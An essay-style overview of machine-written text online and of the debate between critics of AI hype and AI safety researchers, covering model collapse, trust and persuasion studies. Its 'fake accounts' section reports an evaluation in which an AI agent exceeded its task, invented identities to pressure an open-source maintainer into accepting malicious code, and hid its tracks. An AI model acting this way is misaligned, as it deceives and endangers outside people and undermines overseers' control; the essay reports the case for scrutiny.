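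Prevention seems to work better than cleanup. Wiki Education began emailing new editors as soon as the detector flagged their drafts. It had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles in the second half of 2025, but only 5% did. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation has no good way to measure how much the detector misses, so some participants may have learned to disguise the text.

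Estimates of AI use in scientific papers vary fivefold depending on the method. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) finds signs of AI use in around 10% of papers published in 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the figure for full biomedical papers at 52% that year and almost 90% by the end of 2025. It argues that the usual method, which looks for words that suddenly became more common, systematically misses assisted papers. Its estimate depends on knowing how people would now write without AI, and is too high if scientists have picked up words typical of AI text from reading it.

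Most of this help is probably harmless editing, but some of it introduces references to works that do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 such references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. Many papers contained a few, and only a small number had reference lists made up largely of them. This pattern suggests that ordinary researchers are failing to check what a model gave them, not committing wholesale fraud.

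### Models trained on machine-written text

The 2021 paper warned that models retrained on their own output would amplify prejudice. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied how repeated retraining affects the models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth round, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

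The simplest version of the process starts with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Each round draws n samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood. The new curve's variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Because samples always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each round. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. Rare values in the tails disappear first. In a language model, the tails would be unusual facts, opinions and ways of writing.

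Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the experiment throws away the old data, which developers have no reason to do. Suppose instead that each round adds its n samples to a pool and fits the curve to the whole pool. In round k, the new samples make up 1/k of the pool, and the variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(nk²). With n = 100, about 98% of the variance remains, however many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value if the data accumulate. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when data accumulated. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping a tenth of the original text prevented most of the damage.

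But in a later theoretical paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even 1% synthetic data can keep a regression model from improving as its training set grows. Keeping the old data would then stop models from getting worse but not guarantee that they improve. Dolezal and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the damage builds up in the same way when the text comes from many different models, as it does on the web. They expect the later stages of training to avoid this damage because developers mostly generate fresh data for them.

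Language models have so far not collapsed as predicted. The machine-written share of the web rose from near zero to about a quarter while the models became good enough to prove new theorems. Developers filter their data and train on outputs that pass a test, such as verification by a proof checker, which removes many of the errors that would otherwise build up. There is stronger evidence for the predicted loss of variety. Dolezal and colleagues found that the AI websites in their sample were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other websites were.

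### What readers believe

Readers once had some reason to trust a long, well-organised article, because writing one took work. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) argue in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* that length and organisation lose their value as signs of reliability when such an article takes almost no work to produce. As a result, readers could come to distrust careful writers too.

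Dolezal and colleagues surveyed 303 American adults and reported that 75% agreed they encounter false information more often as AI content spreads. The published shares for agreement, disagreement and neutrality add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong, but a majority agreed even if the 75% is too high by the full 10 points. Across all the survey's questions, people who dislike AI or seldom use it were more likely to believe it has bad effects, so the answers may reflect attitudes to AI more than experience of the web.

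The same study found no statistically significant increase in the rate of false claims in months with more AI text. But the test was small enough that it could easily have missed a real change. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, which gives at most 250 articles across 33 months, or fewer than eight a month.

Experiments can test whether AI text causes distrust, which surveys cannot do. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025) describes an experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers then trusted news less, including the newspaper itself. They also visited its website 2.5% more often over the following days and were more likely to be subscribers five months later.

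The experiment partly supports Shah and Bender's prediction. Awareness of synthetic media lowered trust in a good source but made that source more valuable to people who already knew it. The result may not hold for a new website without a reputation, or for readers with no newspaper they trust. The experiment also used images and a reminder about them, not years of exposure to synthetic text.

### Websites that lose their visitors

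Websites have long let search engines use their pages because the engines sent back visitors, who then subscribed, saw advertisements or contributed content. When an AI answer gives people the information directly, fewer of them visit the site. Mitra and colleagues call this the "paradox of reuse", because the more useful a site is to the search company, the less reason anyone has to visit it.

Pew recorded a drop in clicks when AI summaries appeared, which is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Overall traffic figures are even harder to interpret. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) reports that Wikipedia's monthly traffic fell by 6.1% while ChatGPT's grew by 13%, but this does not show that one change caused the other.

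The evidence from Stack Overflow is better because it includes comparison groups. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. Programmers who ask a chatbot in private leave no public answer for other people to read or for future models to train on. This damages the information ecosystem even when the chatbot's answers are correct, and more accurate chatbots would make the damage worse.

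### Supply and attention

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made the main objection to fears about volume. They point out that false stories were plentiful and cheap to produce before language models, yet most people saw few of them. A small group who look for such stories consume most of them. Misinformation is therefore limited by how many people want it and how much attention they have to give, and a larger supply changes little.

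Two findings suggest that readers meet less machine-written text than the totals imply. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the most central group, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central group, which includes small businesses and personal sites. On American government sites it was about 6%. Graphite says that AI articles largely do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, and suspects that this is why publishers stopped increasing the share of AI articles. Both findings have limits, since the ranking counts links rather than visits and Graphite sells advice on getting pages found.

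The objection is weaker where software chooses what people read, because the supply of fabricated pages can then matter even if no reader wants them. A chatbot's answer about a news story may draw on propaganda that the user wasn't looking for, as in NewsGuard's 2025 test. When few reliable sites have covered a subject, a handful of fabricated pages may make up most of the chatbot's search results.

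The spread of machine-written text also affects people who have to read everything they receive. Stack Overflow's moderators, Wikipedia's editors and the reviewers for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, can't ignore bad writing the way ordinary readers can. In November 2026, the public list for STOC 2027 had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for previous editions. The programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

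Many of those papers may be correct, given what models can now prove, but they still take up the time of the few people able to judge them. The committee lets authors use AI but limits each to five submissions, publishes the submissions under their names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

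## "The AI Con" and the disagreement with AI safety researchers, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. This open letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. Its first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots" among the research showing that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, even though that paper had said that language models understand nothing.

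The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarking and provenance systems to help people tell real material from synthetic. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute said it did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market.

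*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published within days of the letter by Gebru's institute, DAIR, traced the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It called for laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the paper's four authors agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds". Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

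The two sets of demands overlapped a good deal, but their main measures addressed different problems. A pause would have done nothing about the text that existing models were already producing, and labels and disclosure would have done little to stop a lab from training a dangerous successor.

### The argument of the book

Bender and Hanna set out their position at length in *The AI Con* (2025), which followed several years of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In an interview about the book, Because Language's *The A.I. Con*, Bender describes a con with several levels. The lowest is a "parlor trick" in which companies sell a program that mimics the shape of communication as one that understands it. Other sales pitches depend on it, including claims that schools can hire fewer teachers because every pupil will have a personal tutor, or that a chatbot can stand in for a psychotherapist.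 The highest level is a demand for everyone's data and a great deal of capital, on the grounds that otherwise someone else, usually China, will build the bad AI.

Bender (2026) also treats the name "artificial intelligence" as part of the con. *Artificial Intelligence* traces the term to a grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. They needed a label that would tie together a mixed set of problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from the rival field of cybernetics. People now apply the label to protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation, face matching and chatbots. Bender argues that this creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when "these are all separate systems". She and Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" so that people don't look for a speaker behind the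 words.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make the related argument that words such as "hallucination", "alignment" and "agent" each have a narrow technical definition and a broader, more human meaning, and that people in the field use both at once. Their abstract appears in Language Log's *Archive for August, 2026*.

Bender is right that a protein predictor and a chatbot have little in common, and that success with one is little evidence of success with the other. But she also lists translation among the separate systems, which is out of date. A single chatbot now translates, writes software and describes pictures, and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was general-purpose. Companies may exaggerate how well their products do many unrelated tasks, but a single product can do them.

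Much of the book is about how synthetic text and images affect people's work. Bender's most alarming example in the interview is guides to edible mushrooms, apparently machine-written, sold on Amazon. She says people have ended up in hospital after following one. Hanna likens such books to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so much junk traffic that real visitors can't get through. Bender also points out that most working artists live on jobs such as illustrating magazine articles. If those jobs go to image generators, young artists lose the income and the practice that would have made some of them great.

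Emily Bender and Alex Hanna worry that news and scientific institutions will replace the people whose judgement makes their output worth trusting. In April 2026, their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, reported on a 24-hour walkout at the news organisation ProPublica, where managers had refused to rule out layoffs related to AI. On their podcast of the same name, the answer to whether AI will someday do all scientific research was "Not likely".

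Bender describes an automatic summary as papier-mâché, made of scraps of the original and bits of the training data shaped to look like a summary. A reader can't tell what it left out, yet the purpose of a summary is to show what matters most. This is a fair warning about any unchecked summary, including one written by a person, but it doesn't show how often today's automatic summaries go wrong.

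The book treats predictions of doom and of abundance as two forms of the same hype. People who expect AI to cure every disease and people who expect it to kill everyone both assume it will become enormously powerful, and a warning that a product might end the world also advertises the product. When Senator Bernie Sanders warned of existential danger in December 2025, the newsletter's headline was "Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom".

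The book's case depends on models not becoming powerful. This is a factual question, and the assumption that they are becoming powerful is not false just because two groups share it.

### Firm resistance

The book recommends asking what a system's inputs and outputs are, how it was evaluated and who benefits from it. It also recommends union bargaining, regulation, ridicule and, often, refusal. But in the interview, Bender calls spell checkers, transcription and machine translation useful, provided their makers are open about how accurate the tools are.

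Bender's position on chatbots has hardened. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, she and Decca Muldowney, a journalist at Gebru's institute, criticise people who acknowledge the harms but still leave room for responsible use (Bender and Muldowney, 2026). They call this middle ground "untenable" and list six habits of people who take it. Three of these are hearing criticism of the technology as criticism of its users, citing scientific results from other fields known only through excited press coverage that obscures which technology produced them, and claiming that one's own use is careful. They reply to this last claim that such users have no way of knowing they are safe.

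They suggest naming the particular technology and asking which values its use serves. They argue that the usefulness of optical character recognition, which journalists and researchers have long used to turn images of text into text, doesn't justify using a chatbot for the same job, let alone for others. On social media, Bender (2026) presented the piece as a move towards "firm 'AI' resistance".

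Some users can check whether a language model's output is right, though. Hedvig Skirgård, who co-hosted the book interview, told Bender and Hanna that she gives faulty code to a language model, reads the suggested fix and runs it to see whether the result is reasonable. Mathematicians can run a proof through a checker. The objection to press coverage doesn't apply to the 2026 mathematics, because the papers are public and a language model produced them.

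Bender also says in the interview, "I do my very best to never experience synthetic text." This habit is awkward for someone who makes confident claims about what current systems can't do, though it is consistent with her principles and she can draw on other people's measurements.

### What the safety researchers fear

In this section, "AI safety researchers" means those mainly concerned with severe harm from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Their concerns include the information ecosystem. The first of the pause letter's questions about what AI might do is "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?"

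Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower version of the danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, vote, buy and create. As AI takes over that work and thinking, people can lose influence and these institutions can drift away from human interests without any machine seizing power. Each step may look sensible, because the AI works well and a company or ministry that declines to delegate to it falls behind those that do.

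| | Bender, Hanna and colleagues | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | Companies that sell systems as something they are not, and readers who trust fluent text | Systems that pursue goals in ways nobody intended, and competition that rewards delegating to them |
| Effect of greater capability | More misplaced trust | More persuasion, deception and dependence |
| Who is responsible | Whoever builds or deploys the system | Developers, and governments that fail to restrain a race between them |
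| What to do | Label, document, organise, refuse | Test, monitor, align, and if necessary pause |

Both camps want provenance systems, disclosure by developers, outside scrutiny and liability for harm. Some researchers have also tried to connect the two camps' concerns. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter cites in the same footnote as "Stochastic Parrots", argues that the social and political harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a public that can't agree on which sources to believe would respond badly to a pandemic. On this view, someone who cares only about human survival still has reason to clean up the information ecosystem.

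### Whether talk of extinction distracts

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies building the technology (Goudarzi, 2023). This seemed to fit the charge that such warnings serve the industry and distract from what it is doing now.

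In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge, that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, using news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or promoted its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about the present harms to begin with.

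*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying only, in a University of Zurich press release, that debating distant dangers need not make people less watchful about today's. A survey respondent can worry about both at once, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. The complaint in the 2023 reply was about the direction of public debate and regulation, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that the experiments leave open questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulation.

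*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms, and finds some of the steps weak. One step is that such talk drives hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did raise investment, showing that it causes this distraction would require a further argument.

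Some evidence also suggests that warning about extinction is a poor way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who follow their advice will talk about many of the harms that Bender and Hanna accuse them of ignoring.

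The charge of distraction is wrong about what ordinary people worry about. No one has tested whether it holds for legislators and funders, which would require evidence from budgets and bills.

### Systems that are accurate and persuasive

Safety researchers can make the opposite charge, that people who deny what models can do have no explanation for the harm done by models that work. The charge is half right. Bender does explain why even a perfectly accurate searchbot would be harmful, but her argument is about looking things up, and in it she says little about systems that change people's minds or make decisions for them.

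Persuasion is the better studied of the two. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about political issues. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to about 50% more persuasive, and the right prompt made them up to about 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than model size or tailoring the message to the individual. The models persuaded people mainly by filling their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

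This result should trouble both camps. The systems measurably persuaded people, so calling them a parlour trick isn't enough. But their persuasiveness came largely from developers' and operators' choices about training and prompts, which is where Bender and Hanna would look. The loss of accuracy is also close to what the 2021 paper warned about, since people receive many confident claims from a system that no one has made answerable for their truth.

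### The fake accounts

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise in which AI agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, instead tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, it wrote to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

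AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

The incident is a very clear example of what Bender and colleagues fear. The maintainer received fluent messages from several apparent people, none of whom existed, and the messages worked, as far as they did, by exploiting the trust between volunteers. AISI's decisions also contributed. It had turned on internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters and relied on general security monitoring that noticed the activity only afterwards. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules.

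Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to succeed as intended. Uninstructed deception of this kind is the safety researchers' central fear, and it depends on capability, because a weaker model would not have managed to research a stranger, invent colleagues and hide what it had done.

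In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulated settings. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test. Thinking it was in a simulation might excuse the attacks, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

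"Synthetic text extruding machine" is a poor description of this system. It explains why the messages had no author to hold to account, but not why they were all aimed at getting one piece of code approved. Freire and colleagues offer a more useful term, "agentic tool", for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy while people remain responsible for its design and use. Under this term, one can say that the model deceived the maintainer and that AISI and Anthropic are accountable for it.

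The behaviour does not simply rise with capability either. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output also described the situation as a test more often, which makes the improvement harder to trust.

### The position in between

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree with the safety researchers that AI is transformative and improving quickly, and with many of the industry's critics that human institutions limit what it does. They expect organisations to change more slowly than models, and so to determine how fast the transformation happens. In the earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI to electricity and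 the internet and rejected the idea of treating it as a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues place their view between two others. The first holds that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and they note that some of the industry's fiercest critics and its chief executives share this belief. The second treats existing professions and rules as fixed and tries to fit the technology around them. They give the example of medicine, where clinical trials become the bottleneck if AI finds drugs faster. People who hold the second view tend to stop at that observation, while Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

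Bender and Hanna fit the second description only in part. They resist adoption and defend workers' jobs, but they don't think existing institutions are fine as they are. They do disagree directly with Kapoor and colleagues about legal advice. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they say nobody should use a chatbot for medical or legal advice, whereas Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo to the public's detriment. People who can't afford a lawyer have more to lose from a ban, so the case for one should depend on how often the advice is wrong and what these people would do without it.

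Kapoor and colleagues also give reason to doubt both camps' forecasts. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This result supports the podcast's doubts about automated science more than the mathematics does, but it covers only the agents of 2026, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

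Their preferred defence is resilience, meaning a society that can withstand harmful uses of AI even when developers fail to prevent them. They call it the most neglected part of managing AI risk. The fake-accounts case shows both its value and its limits. A person stopped the malicious code by reading and rejecting it, but AISI admits that several cases were close, and many of the people who do this work are volunteers with little time.
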